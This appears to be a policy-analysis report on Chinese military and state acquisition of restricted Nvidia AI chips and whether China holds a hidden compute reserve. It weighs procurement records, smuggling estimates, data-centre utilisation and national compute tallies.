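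To turn the count into a share, researchers would need to know what fraction of the chips purchased are named in a public record. The institutions bought about 560 chips if that fraction is one in ten, and 56,000 if it is one in a thousand. C4ADS says its figure is almost certainly too low, but nobody knows by how much.

One university's records suggest the undercount may be large. WireScreen (2026), a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, found 54 purchases of advanced AI equipment by Tsinghua University in seven months of 2025 and 2026. The contracts covered A100s and H100s as well as RTX 5090 gaming cards. The two studies overlap by only a couple of months, and one counts purchases while the other counts chips, so their totals can't be added or compared directly.

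Some buyers have much closer links to the armed forces. Baptista (2026) reported in *Chinese universities with military links bought Super Micro servers* that four universities, two of them linked to the PLA, had bought servers with restricted chips over the previous year. It was unclear how the suppliers had got them. In June 2026 Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs With Ties to Military* found that at least seven universities that support the armed forces or defence industry were seeking H200s. Two of them, Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical, belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities that train many of the defence industry's engineers.

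At least one such university seems to have succeeded. Baptista (2026), in *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, reported that a blacklisted university with deep army ties bought H200s in October. This may be the purchase of two H200s whose price gave a rough check on the grey market. If so, it fits the general pattern of strong military links and very small quantities.

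### What the army's own tenders show

WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) is the largest published study of the Chinese military's demand for AI chips. It examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, more than 540 of which named a specific accelerator. The buyers came from all the main service branches, including the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles.

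| Nvidia chip | Records naming it | Start of US restriction |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | 2022 |
| A800 | 70 | 2023 |
| H100 | 58 | 2022 |
| H800 | 17 | 2023 |

These are counts of documents, each of which may be for one chip or hundreds. The A100 figure also includes requests made before the AI controls covered the chip in October 2022, although some of the military buyers were already on the US blacklist.

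The title of WireScreen's study claims more than its records show. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) notes that the documents record suppliers agreeing to deliver, but not the deliveries. John Costello, who wrote the study, nevertheless told the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. That is too strong for any single contract, but it is hard to believe that suppliers failed to deliver on all of them over six years, especially while dealers were openly selling the same chips in Chinese cities.

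Most of the requests with known quantities are small. In January 2024 a Beijing unit of the Cyberspace Force, the army's cyber branch, sought four servers with A100s. Such servers usually hold up to eight chips, so the order was for perhaps 32. The unit required the servers to run hashcat, a password-cracking program. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes a signals intelligence unit in Nanjing that included four Nvidia workstations in a building contract worth 2.56 million yuan.

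The biggest contract is far larger than the others. The National University of Defense Technology, on the US blacklist since 2015, awarded about $55 million for a computing cluster of 474 nodes, or connected servers. A node may hold several accelerators or none. At $10,000 to $30,000 a chip, the whole sum would buy roughly 1,800 to 5,500 accelerators, with nothing left for the rest of the machine. Even 2,000 fast chips would make a cluster about as large as the one DeepSeek used to train V3.

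McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* gives more detail about what military units want the chips for. In May 2025 an army laboratory requested sixteen H100s to research electromagnetic and infrared modelling with the help of Chinese language models. Another request, two months later, was for a server with H20s to run simulations. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, but they say they can't tell from the documents how much of it the army uses.

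The army has also had trouble getting what it asked for. After the 2022 and 2023 controls, some tenders from the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, one of the Cyberspace Force's main research institutes, failed and had to be reissued in another form. Chinese internet companies received an estimated 237,000 A800s and H800s in the year between those controls. If the government had been directing those purchases for military use, or holding a reserve, the institute would presumably not have had to search the open market for a few servers. Bureaucracy may have kept the chips from the institute, but the failed tenders are still evidence against a central programme that supplied the army from the companies' stocks.

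### The data centres in Xinjiang

Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* summarises a July 2025 Bloomberg report on plans for a much larger concentration of banned chips in the deserts of western China. The developers, mostly in Xinjiang and some in neighbouring Qinghai, wanted more than 115,000 H100s and H200s. About 80,500 would go to a single state-owned data centre in Yiwu County, Xinjiang.

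This is the closest thing in the public evidence to a centrally run frontier effort, which would need a very large number of chips at one site. The planned total equals about a quarter of the computing power that Chinese companies had legally bought from Nvidia by April 2025.

The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* reports that Bloomberg found the plans in investment approvals, bidding papers and company filings. The headline is wrong, because the article questions whether China can obtain the chips. According to a passage of the Bloomberg report reproduced on the links page skybrian, reporters found no evidence that China had gathered 115,000 banned chips or could do so. They also found no evidence that smaller quantities had gone to centralised sites. People familiar with US investigations had not known about the construction and knew of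 no smuggling network that could supply so many chips to one place.

Builders were nevertheless at work in Yiwu. A local government or developer that needs land, electricity and investors has a reason to announce an ambitious project before it has the equipment. The approval of 115,000 chips is therefore better evidence of local ambition than of a hidden stockpile.

The expected use was also commercial, with the data centres training language models for Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, The Asia Business Daily reports. State ownership would give officials more influence over who rented the computing power, but it wouldn't mean that the military was renting it. If regulators applied the reported ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centres to Yiwu a few months later, the operator would have had to drop the plan or use Chinese chips.

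Xinjiang raises a separate concern because the authorities there run an extensive surveillance system aimed at Uyghurs and other minorities. For the C4ADS report *Hardwired Repression*, Kondi (2026) searched about 420,000 projects approved in the region for mentions of data centres. The Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation that several governments have sanctioned over the persecution of Uyghurs, owned and operated several of the data centres in 2025.

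Surveillance can run on ordinary hardware. Kondi describes a vocational school run by the Corps that paid about $113,000 for a system to track its students. Fifteen facial recognition devices control the doors and the cafeteria, and ten desktop computers with Nvidia gaming cards process the images. The export controls don't cover these cards because they are too weak. Kondi warns against treating the school as typical, but the case shows that a state can use Nvidia chips for repression without stockpiling or smuggling any.

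### DeepSeek as a test case

US officials allege that DeepSeek obtained banned chips and that it knowingly helps the Chinese military. The public evidence for both allegations is thin. There is much stronger evidence that the Chinese army uses DeepSeek's models, which it could do even if both allegations were false.

DeepSeek's documented chips are legal. They are the H800s it says it used to train V3 and the A100s its parent, High-Flyer, bought before the ban. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that the company also had "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls. NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls* reports that the official would not say whether the attempts had succeeded. Three other sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had acquired H100s after the ban, though far fewer than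 the 50,000 a rival's chief executive had claimed. Nvidia said its review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s.

In February 2026, a senior US official made the more specific allegation that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia has never had permission to sell in China. The official said the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that the official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek got the chips. Nvidia declined to comment.

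The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical traces of American chips from the model. That may be true, but it makes the allegation hard to test, because finding no traces would fit both the official's account and an innocent one. Smuggling on the scale Epoch AI estimates makes it quite plausible that a leading AI company has some Blackwells. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions about the chips on either occasion, but its silence is weak evidence either way, since it rarely has much to gain from discussing the subject.

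The State Department official said that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to military and intelligence operations, and that this support went beyond the models anyone can download. The official cited more than 150 references to the company in procurement records of the army and the defence industry. Reuters could not verify the records. Even if the number is right, a reference doesn't show that DeepSeek took part, because a contractor can download one of its models and install it for an army unit without contacting the company.

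McFaul and Bresnick found requests in army documents for systems built on DeepSeek's models. One unit wanted a system for translation, document writing and flight path analysis. Another request was for a way to command groups of unmanned vehicles, and a unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training range that could work with DeepSeek to carry out "intelligent attack". The requests leave little doubt that the army wants to use the models, but they don't show whether suppliers completed the systems or how well they work.

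The US government has not published the evidence behind its allegations. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a committee of several agencies approved adding DeepSeek to the trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The approval suggests that officials in several agencies took the case seriously, though outsiders can't judge their reasons. According to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded by accusing Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security", which doesn't address what the company did.

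DeepSeek could have bought its H800s in 2023 for purely commercial reasons and still have produced a model that the army wanted in 2025, without anyone transferring a chip. Nvidia's engineers gave DeepSeek technical help in 2024, and John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, later criticised the results. But in his letter, quoted in The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, he acknowledged that there was no public indication of military use at the time.

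### Does military-civil fusion make every stockpile a military one?

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of sharing technology, people and resources between civilian organisations and the armed forces. Its roots go back to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged military factories to make civilian goods. President Hu Jintao introduced the policy in its present form in 2007, and it became a national strategy under Xi Jinping in 2015. McFaul and colleagues say its two main aims are to give the army access to civilian technology and to bring more competition into a defence industry long dominated by inefficient state companies. Beijing has used the term less often in recent years, but the policy's goals seem unchanged.

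People who think the policy makes private stockpiles dangerous point out that the army increasingly buys from ordinary companies. McFaul and colleagues examined 338 organisations that had each won at least two AI-related army contracts. Nearly three quarters were firms that reported no state ownership, and these firms had won 764 contracts. Tyler Jost, a specialist in Chinese politics at Brown University, told The Wire China that the Communist Party's unique control over universities sets China apart from the United States. On this view, the army can use the chips in commercial data centres whenever the Party wants it to.

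US government designations partly reflect this reasoning. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved sales of about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). These four companies account for 31 percent of the approved chips. All four are on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), although some approved buyers were added to the list only after receiving their licences.

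The Pentagon's list identifies companies, not the use of particular chips, so it would be misleading to say that the United States approved 272,000 chips for the Chinese military. Alibaba and Baidu strongly reject the list's label, according to *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026). The licence records also don't show that the chips were delivered or used, because they mark the licences "Approved, not shipped", as EconoTimes (2026) reports in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*.

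Sceptics reply that China has only partly achieved its aim of fusion. McFaul and colleagues say the procurement reforms had mixed results, and that it is unclear whether the policy explains the private firms' success. State companies and defence-linked research institutions still made up eleven of the top fifteen suppliers. A Beihang graduate told The Wire China that military contracts were a small part of the university's work, and compared it to American universities that do research for the Pentagon.

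The army buys chips through public tenders, shell companies and suppliers with a handful of employees. It would have little need to do this if it could simply draw on companies' chips, which supports the sceptics on this point. In a war, the government could requisition a data centre, but most governments have some power to direct private industry in an emergency.

Every private stockpile is therefore potentially military, but this tells us little about intent, since it is as true of chips a company bought in a panic before a ban as of chips it bought in an ordinary year. It matters more for export decisions, because a government that fears military use has to consider what might happen to the chips after the sale, whatever the buyer now intends.

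### Why are the known military purchases so small?

Nvidia says the army doesn't need its chips. A spokesperson told The Wire China that it was "silly" to suggest the PLA relied on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" when China had plenty of its own. Another told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on networks of 100,000 chips or more, far more than the army had requested. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this argument, and "a few dozen" is hard to reconcile with hundreds of tenders and a $55 million cluster.

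But a modest need for chips is a good explanation for much of the pattern. The 100,000-chip comparison applies to training the largest models, and the army can use models that companies have already trained. One of the models that the army laboratory wanted to run on its sixteen H100s has about 70 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of two H100s, so the laboratory could run eight copies at once.

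The army's published spending also looks modest. The 2,090 AI-related award notices with a stated value totaled $535.5 million over two years. If the army had spent all of it on chips at $30,000 each, it would have bought fewer than 18,000, but the money also paid for things like autonomous vehicles and virtual reality systems. Chinese chips also meet some of the need, as many of the tenders that McFaul and Bresnick read require domestic technology.

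Renting could hide much more military use. The Joint Logistics Support Force, which handles the army's supplies, awarded a contract worth about $2.8 million for GPU time to Paratera, a listed Chinese company that sells computing power. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, that would pay for 160 chips running all year. In July 2024 another unit asked for time on a supercomputer whose supplier could provide A100s or an older Nvidia chip. Rented chips stay in a civilian data centre, where they look like commercial stock, and a company can switch them from a military customer to a shopping website within hours.

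Secrecy is the hardest explanation to test, because classified programmes would not appear in any of these studies. Some army buyers conceal their names, and units have asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands so that the purchase looks domestic. But the army has also named banned chips in public tenders for years, including for password cracking, which suggests it is not determined to hide its interest in them.

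Visible purchases were rare even before the chip controls gave the army a reason to hide them. Fifotech's *AMD, NVIDIA, Intel's Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army, Warns Report* summarises an earlier CSET study of more than 20,000 army contracts from 2020, in which researchers found only 11 purchases of the American processors they were looking for. Later studies used different records and search methods, so the counts can't be used to establish a trend. But the low 2020 count makes it less likely that secrecy alone explains why the known quantities are small.

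The military's modest need for chips and its ability to rent them probably explain most of the visible pattern, and neither requires a large stockpile. A secret programme with a few thousand chips is quite possible, since even the defence university's one published contract could have paid for that many. One with hundreds of thousands would be much harder to hide, because it would need buildings, electricity and enough chips to leave a gap in national tallies of who holds them.

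## Does China hold more computing power than its known uses explain?

China seems to have more computing power than its known uses explain. By early 2026 the chips in the country had the computing power of about 1.8 million H100s, while Chinese companies' known services and training runs appeared to need the equivalent of fewer than 600,000. Idle data centres and work that analysts failed to count could account for the whole difference. But both estimates are so uncertain that a secret programme using the equivalent of 100,000 H100s could account for part of it without analysts noticing.

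Both estimates come from ChinaTalk, where Aqib Zakaria added up China's chips and Nick Corvino estimated how much computing its AI work requires. Each arrived at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, and they compared results only after finishing. The match depends almost entirely on one assumption, so it is weaker confirmation than it looks.

### Counting the chips

| Source of the chips | Estimate (H100e) | Range |
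|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The rented chips are the largest group, and their number is the least certain. Zakaria started from data centres that Chinese companies are known to use abroad, such as a large ByteDance site in Johor, Malaysia, then scaled the figure up to allow for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100e, with the low end more likely.

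Rented chips don't belong in a test for a hidden stockpile. Foreign companies own them, and the US government can cut off access, as it began to do in November 2026, so they would make a very poor wartime reserve. Chinese customers also seem to rent them to use them rather than stockpile them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200s in Japan, and that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's capacity for five to seven years. Without the rented chips, the total falls to about 1.8 million H100e.

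Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100e were smuggled. If that is about a third of the total, the total is about 2 million H100e. ChinaTalk took its figures for legal purchases and for Huawei from Epoch's data, so this isn't an independent check.

The Chinese government's statistics are more independent. China had 788 exaflops (EFLOPS) of AI computing power in June 2025, measured in 16-bit arithmetic, according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). One exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (ServerNews, 2026) gives the industry ministry's figure a year later as 2,185 EFLOPS. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the official stock grew from roughly 800,000 to 2.2 million H100e. ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for early 2026 lies between the two.

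Chips that entered China but are missing from the official statistics could in principle point to secret facilities. However, it is unclear which chips officials count, and the estimates could easily be wrong by several hundred thousand H100 equivalents.

### Counting the work

Corvino estimates that running finished models for users takes 237,000 H100e working around the clock. Companies that build AI models into their own software account for the largest share, about 50,000 H100e. Corvino assumes that these companies use about 40 percent as much computing as their American counterparts. Some 300 million casual chatbot users, who each make a handful of short queries a day, need only about 1,000 H100e in total.

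A service needs more chips than this because demand drops at night and operators keep spare capacity for busy periods. ChinaTalk assumes installed chips are working 55 percent of the time. Dividing 237,000 by 0.55 gives 431,000 H100e.

To estimate the computing needed for training, Corvino started with the 2.788 million H800-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 and added 50 percent, suspecting that Chinese developers understate their computing. Corvino then estimated the training done each year by five large companies, ten medium-sized ones, five state and military-related organisations, and developers of video, image and self-driving systems. The total was 298 million H100e-hours. If training chips run for four months a year and do useful work 80 percent of that time, each provides 2,336 hours, so the work requires about 128,000 H100e.

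Training and running models therefore need about 558,000 H100e together, which Corvino treats as the minimum China must have installed. Corvino then assumes that 20 percent of all the chips China has ever bought are in use at any given moment, and divides by that share to estimate a total stock of about 2.8 million H100e.

### Why the agreement proves little

The 20 percent utilisation figure comes from conversations with other analysts and figures they had proposed. Corvino considers anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible. The stock would be 5.6 million H100e at 10 percent and 1.9 million at 30 percent. Small changes in this assumption affect the estimate most when utilisation is low. Raising it from 10 to 11 percent lowers the estimate by about 500,000 H100e, while raising it from 29 to 30 percent lowers it by only about 60,000.

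The calculation also counts some idle time twice. The 558,000 H100e already include chips that sit idle at night for lack of users and training chips that are unused for two thirds of the year. Only about 271,000 H100e would be working at an average moment, with 237,000 running models and about 34,000 training them. Dividing 271,000 by the assumed utilisation instead gives much lower totals.

| Assumed utilisation of all chips | ChinaTalk's method | Counting idle time once |
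|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million H100e | 2.7 million H100e |
| 20% | 2.8 million H100e | 1.4 million H100e |
| 30% | 1.9 million H100e | 0.9 million H100e |

The demand count gives no reason to prefer 2.8 million to the other totals in the table. ChinaTalk acknowledges that both analysts could be wrong, with errors that cancel out.

### How large a programme could stay hidden?

If China has 1.8 million H100e at home and its known work needs 558,000, the implied utilisation is about 31 percent. This counts all chips in service, including those waiting for the next user. Only about 15 percent of the chips would be calculating at an average moment.

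A secret government programme with another 100,000 H100e would raise the share in service by 5.5 percentage points, from 31 to about 36 percent. Nobody could detect that increase, because the estimates are too uncertain. Corvino's plausible range for utilisation is 20 points wide. The share would be 19 percent if the estimates for legal, smuggled and Chinese-made chips were all at the top of their ranges, and 49 percent if they were all at the bottom.

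A programme of that size could do a great deal. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's entire computing capacity at the end of 2023 was about 103,000 H100e. That capacity drew roughly 0.2 gigawatts of power. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the total capacity of Chinese data centres at more than 24 gigawatts, and Chinese builders routinely finish 100-megawatt sites in under a year. A programme like this might therefore need only two sites of that size and less than 1 percent of national data-centre capacity, though it would need more power if it used older or less efficient chips.

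Hiding an effort to match today's leading American developers would be much harder. Epoch estimates that at the end of 2025, five of them each used between 615,000 and 1.7 million H100e. Matching even the smallest of those fleets would take a third of China's computing power and raise the share in service to about 65 percent. The programme would also have to either rely on many Ascends and H20s, which are poorly suited to large training runs, or take most of the country's better chips from companies that would notice the loss.

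Not all of the gap is available for hidden state use, because the demand count already includes some. In addition to state and military-related training, Corvino allows 45,000 H100e for a group of uses that includes government surveillance, military-related work and industrial systems. Corvino is less confident in this figure than in any other. China has an estimated 600 to 700 million surveillance cameras, and it is unclear how much of their footage needs data-centre chips. If the 45,000 were doubled, known uses would need another 82,000 H100e, nearly as much as the imagined secret programme.

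Commercial work may be undercounted too. Epoch estimates that OpenAI split its 1.7 million H100e about evenly between research and development and running its models. The research and development share, nearly 900,000 H100e, is about seven times what Corvino allows for training in all of China. Most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, whereas Corvino based the Chinese estimate on a final run and added an allowance for experiments. Chinese companies can't afford to experiment on OpenAI's scale. But if they used another 200,000 H100e for experiments, the share in service would rise to 42 percent without any secret programme.

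### Idle data centres

Low utilisation is often reported in the Chinese data-centre industry. The most quoted figure, that up to 80 percent of new computing capacity is unused, comes from Chinese news outlets. MIT Technology Review repeated it in a report that AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) summarises. An article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026), criticises a JPMorgan report for applying a similar figure to data centres in general, most of which have little to do with AI. The utilisation figure of under 5 percent in The Star's *China sees glut of AI data centres* (2024) refers to ordinary processors in private servers, not AI chips.

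More specific estimates are mostly between 20 and 33 percent:

- In the first half of 2024, customers used 560 million of the 1.7 billion card-hours that Chinese AI computing centres supplied, or about a third, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s Weird Chip Surplus, Explained*. A card-hour is one accelerator available for one hour.
- In July 2025, four sources told Reuters that utilisation was around 20 to 30 percent, in a story carried by Malay Mail (2025).
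- The AI research institute of the server maker Inspur estimates an average of about 30 percent, according to Huxiu.

These figures may not measure the same thing. Huxiu distinguishes five meanings of utilisation: whether the racks contain machines, whether the machines are switched on, how hard the chips are working, how much training time is lost to delays and failures, and whether anyone is paying. At one centre in western China, with room for about a thousand accelerators, less than half of the rack space was in use and the installed servers were less than 30 percent busy. An analyst could therefore report the centre's utilisation as under 50 percent, under 30 percent or, by multiplying the two, under 15 percent.

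If chips across China were busy 20 to 30 percent of the time, they would be doing the work of about 360,000 to 540,000 H100e. Corvino's count covers only 271,000, some of which must run on rented chips abroad. The remaining work could include a secret programme, but uncounted commercial research could explain it just as well. The reported rates may also be wrong for the country as a whole, because many describe struggling local centres rather than the large cloud companies.

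Most of the known causes of idle computing capacity are ordinary. In 2023 dozens of Chinese companies were racing to train their own large models, and many gave up the following year. Local governments and investors had built data centres in remote regions where electricity was cheap but most customers were far away. Sites that mixed Nvidia and Chinese chips were hard to combine into a single service. TechSpot reports that the monthly rent for a server with eight H100s fell from a peak of about 180,000 yuan to 75,000 by early 2025, and that some operators left their sites idle because running them would have lost money.

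Speculators stockpiled some of the idle chips. One expert quoted by ChinaTalk said many buyers came from outside the industry and "thought hoarding hardware could make money". They put the chips into whatever data centre they could find and lacked the skills to run them reliably. Such a stockpile would show up in national totals just as a government reserve would.

The state contributed to the surplus. Beijing has openly encouraged local governments to build somewhat ahead of demand, according to Tao. A project manager told Reuters that investors expected government bodies and state-owned companies to become customers. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) describes the construction as a state-driven campaign and says that large new data centres serve military applications. Some may, but military work would make those centres busier, so it can't explain why others are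 idle.

Beijing's reaction suggests that it did not want the idle capacity. In 2025 the NDRC reviewed data centres across the country, tightened scrutiny of new projects and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. It also planned to require new centres to have customers and meet a minimum level of utilisation. The industry ministry was working with the state telecoms companies on a network to sell the surplus. Beijing would have had little reason to do any of this if it had built up the surplus as a reserve. Still, a national network would also make it easier for the state to find and take over computing power in a crisis.

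It is hard to say whether 31 percent is unusually low by international standards. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that chips anywhere can take weeks or months to go from delivery to operation, and this delay leaves a larger share of chips idle when a fleet is growing quickly. If a country's stock of chips grows by 177 percent in a year, as the official Chinese figures did, a three-month delay means that more than a fifth of its chips are not yet running.

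ChinaTalk cites 40 to 60 percent as a reasonable utilisation rate for a public cloud, 25 to 40 percent for a government cloud and no more than 5 percent for companies' private systems. Outside China, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found in spring 2026 that half of the rental companies surveyed had no H100s or H200s left, and that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before late summer. This suggests higher utilisation than in China's local centres, but customers can leave reserved chips idle, so the bookings don't give a rate to compare with 31 percent.

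### The shortage of 2026

Most of the evidence on idle centres dates from 2024 and 2025. By April 2026, model developers and cloud companies were limiting access and raising prices because they lacked computing power, according to Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026). Caixin's *How U.S. Tech Blockade Sparked China’s AI Chip Boom* (2026) reports that Alibaba and the AI developers Z.ai and Moonshot AI paused or limited new individual subscriptions between April and July. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* reports that rents for H100s in China rose by about 20 to 30 percent from October 2025.

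Caixin cites a state-backed research academy's estimate that demand for AI computing in the first quarter of 2026 was about 5.2 times its level a year earlier (up 417 percent), while supply was about 2.3 times its earlier level (up 128 percent). If utilisation had been 20 to 30 percent at the start and suppliers had met all the new demand, it would have reached roughly 45 to 68 percent. Suppliers evidently did not meet all of it, so the true figure was probably lower. Even so, utilisation rates from 2025 are likely to exaggerate how much capacity was idle a year later.

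The shortage makes it unlikely that the big internet companies hold large reserves of good chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in November 2026 that the company's next model would take longer to train because of the new US restrictions (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* reports that Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028. A company with tens of thousands of spare H800s would presumably use them before telling its shareholders to expect delays or slower growth.

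Some chips in China may be idle even though computing power is in short supply. At an industry conference in November, Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, said that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time" (Yicai Global, *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, 2026). Zheng said spare chips may be the wrong type for the work, far from customers or available only outside peak hours. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) reports that advanced capacity is scarce while weaker chips stay idle because of software problems and poor coordination.

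Much of the remaining surplus is therefore probably chips that few customers want and that would be of little use for training a frontier model. Some could still run finished models, including for the army, so the idle centres might serve as a modest reserve, though nobody built them for that purpose.

The shortage is weaker evidence against a state reserve than against a corporate one. A company that left H100s in storage while rental prices were rising would lose income, but a ministry might accept that loss. Beijing has already let companies go without enough chips by keeping H200s out of the mainland, though that also counts against a reserve of Nvidia chips.

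### What better data could show

The most useful missing information is the utilisation of individual data centres, clearly defined and broken down by chip type. The Chinese government may soon have much of this data, since it aims to connect public computing centres under common standards by 2028, but it might not publish the data.

Outsiders could learn more from electricity use, because a busy accelerator draws far more power than an idle one. A finished building full of chips that used little electricity for months might hold a reserve, or it might have no customers. Heavy use at a site without a known tenant would be a reason to look for a hidden programme. National totals are too coarse for this. Chinese data centres used about 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, and a programme that drew 0.2 gigawatts all year would account for only about 1 percent of that. Everlyn and colleagues come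 closer to the detail required by tracking more than 1,000 Chinese sites and trying to identify who occupies each one.

Better records of remote access would improve estimates of both China's computing supply and its use. ChinaTalk wants Washington to make cloud companies identify their Chinese customers and report how much computing those customers use. If chips abroad do a third of the computing in Corvino's count, the share of chips inside China that are in service falls from 31 to about 20 percent. Analysts also need to know how many chips have failed, since the supply count includes every chip sold.

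Analysts could find a programme of 100,000 H100e by subtracting known uses and ordinary idle capacity from supply only if the combined error in those estimates were well below 100,000. The range for smuggled chips alone is more than a million wide. Even if the combined error were only 1 percent of the chips in China, or about 18,000 H100e, this method would miss a military project with a few thousand accelerators.
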